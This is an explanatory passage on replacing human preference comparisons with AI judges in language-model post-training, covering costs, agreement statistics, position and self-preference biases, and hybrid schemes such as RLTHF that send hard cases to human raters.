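When people compared the two trained models directly, they had no significant preference for either one's summaries or helpful replies. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length cut their win rates against it to 59% and 61%, so more than half of each model's advantage in summaries came from length. Combining human and AI comparisons worked no better than using human ones alone.

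The researchers also tried dropping the reward model. They asked a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10 and took the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each:

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

If the language model gives scores of 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the answer scores 7.5. People preferred this method's summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same small model's comparisons. The scores can't go out of date as old comparisons do, because the language model reads the answers that the model in training has just written. But it has to read every one, which takes more computing than running a small reward model.

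These experiments used 2023 models on short, everyday tasks. They are good evidence that AI comparisons can replace crowd workers' comparisons on such tasks, but they don't show that a model can replace an expert such as a tax lawyer.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison made by an AI cost $0.06 and one made by a human cost $0.67. The gap has probably grown since, because human labour costs about the same as before while models of a given quality keep getting cheaper. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* puts a human comparison at between $1 and more than $10, and an AI one at less than a cent. Neither estimate includes the cost of the people who write the instructions and check samples of the model's work, so the real saving is somewhat smaller.

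### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Developers often justify using a model as a judge by showing that it agrees with people. By that standard, models can look more reliable than people. In *TaP*, Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six models judge the same 300 pairs of answers. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of pairs, and the models agreed with each other on about 90% to 96%. Some models also agreed with a student more often than the other students did.

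The models may have made fewer careless mistakes. But they also learned from similar text, so they may share preferences, and shared mistakes raise agreement among models as they do among people. An average can also hide poor agreement on the cases that matter most. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of medical replies, and in 100 of them the better-written reply gives the wrong dose. If the judge agrees with paediatricians on 95% of the other pairs and on 30% of those 100, its overall agreement is 88.5%. A reward model trained on its choices will still learn that good writing usually outranks the right dose. Crowd workers who don't know the dose might make the same mistakes, and the judge would then agree with them even more often.

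Lee and colleagues found 78% agreement between model and human labels on summaries, but they counted only pairs where the human raters were highly confident, which left out the hard cases. Another of their results suggests that agreement can be a poor guide to which labels work best. They had PaLM 2 L label summaries with either a one-line instruction or detailed instructions and written reasoning. The reward model trained on labels from the one-line instruction predicted human choices more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the summaries of the model trained with the detailed instructions 59% of the time.

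Matching totals are even weaker evidence that a model labels individual items correctly. Kakkar and colleagues checked Claude's labels for harmful reasoning partly by comparing the overall mix of categories with the mix in the human labels, and the two were very close. But if nurses mark 20 of 100 messages as emergencies, a model could also mark 20 and choose the wrong ones.

Model judges also have biases. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to the judge twice, in opposite orders. PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%, nearly always the second. The researchers averaged the two results to offset this bias. If a judge gives 90% to whichever summary it sees first, each summary averages 50%, which removes the false preference but leaves no useful information for training.

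Reversing the order of the answers can't remove a judge's preference for its own writing. Lambert cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models favour their own output. This could matter for a dataset like *TaP*, in which GPT-4 compares five answers and one is always its own, so four of the ten pairs include its answer. If GPT-4 favours its own style, models trained on the data will learn to favour it too. A judge from another company would help, unless it had learned the same style from GPT-4's answers.

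### Which judgments should go to people?

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons have little noise but more bias. More data reduces only the noise. If each judgment has variance σ², and the method as a whole is off by b, the average of n judgments has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose 60% of parents would prefer the warmer of two replies. If a developer asks n parents chosen at random, the bias b is 0 and the expected squared error is 0.24/n. If a model always estimates 70%, its squared error is 0.01 no matter how often the developer asks. Asking 24 parents is as accurate as using the model, and asking more is more accurate. Real raters have biases, such as a preference for longer replies, so the rule slightly overstates their accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical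 Perspective* (2026) also treats AI labels as a possibly biased substitute for human choices, and cites work on using a few good human labels to correct a large number of AI labels.

Several teams have tried to save people's time for the comparisons a model is likely to get wrong. Lambert cites *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues) among the studies that found the best mix sends hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to find the hard ones. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same pairs. The researchers keep a label if the scores strongly support it and reverse it, without asking anyone, if the scores strongly contradict it. People judge some of the pairs in which both responses get similar scores. The researchers then train a new reward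 model on the corrected labels and repeat the process.

Xu and colleagues report that this matched fully human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. At Lee and colleagues' prices, 10,000 comparisons would cost $6,700 if people labelled them all, and about $1,070 if a model labelled them all and people also judged 7%. But matching human labels isn't very demanding for HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets Xu and colleagues used, because its labels seem so unreliable.

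The method is also weakest where a model is confidently wrong. If the model consistently prefers a well-written answer to one with the right dose, the reward model will learn that preference and strongly support the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the confident labels, but fewer than one pair in a thousand, which would be under ten checks for 10,000 pairs. If one in 20 of the confident labels were wrong, ten random checks would have about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes.

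People can also improve the instructions instead of individual labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreements between models to choose which cases experts should examine. A few hours of the experts' time produced guidelines that worked better than a set experts had developed over months. This method would miss any mistake that all the models make, so a developer should also have experts judge a random sample without seeing the models' answers.

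*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a model guided by human labels and given relevant examples for each case matched a set of trusted human labels better than models or people working alone. The researchers also found models more reliable than their annotators on maths and coding. But the trusted labels were the project's own, and the researchers did some of the later annotation themselves, so the result mostly shows that a model can learn one team's standard.

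### Is human data becoming marginal?

There is a strong case that models can do much of this work themselves. Models write most demonstrations, and a new team without much money can train on AI comparisons alone. If a model's label is 65 times cheaper than a crowd worker's and about as useful, few developers will pay for the crowd worker's.

But some of the companies with the best models still pay for human judgment. Lambert writes that leading developers treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for establishing correct answers and for work at the limit of what models can do. Comparing responses has also become demanding work. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's public dataset, three to five people judged each pair of responses. Those judging science questions had a relevant degree, those judging programming had work experience in it,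 and those judging other languages were fluent in them.

The rapid growth in vendors' revenue also suggests that demand is moving to harder work rather than disappearing. Suppose a developer used to buy 100,000 comparisons at $1 each and now buys 100 expert tasks at $1,000 each. It spends the same amount on human data, even though the number of items has become almost negligible. It may then use each task to score thousands of the model's attempts, which gives each person's judgment more influence than before. This shift benefits the pharmacist who writes the tasks, but not the crowd worker who used to compare everyday replies.

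It is harder to predict how long the experts' advantage will last. According to Lambert, within a year or two models went from being unreliable at writing answers to being far better at it than people. They could plausibly take over writing many of the dosing problems too, at least where a program can check the answer. They seem less likely to take over judging how parents react to a blunt reply, because the parents' own reactions are the standard.

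Developers don't publish what share of their comparisons comes from humans and what share from AI, so outsiders can't directly measure the shift from human to AI comparisons. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because what counts as AI feedback can depend on earlier human work. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, the model that criticised harmful answers had learned to be helpful from human raters.
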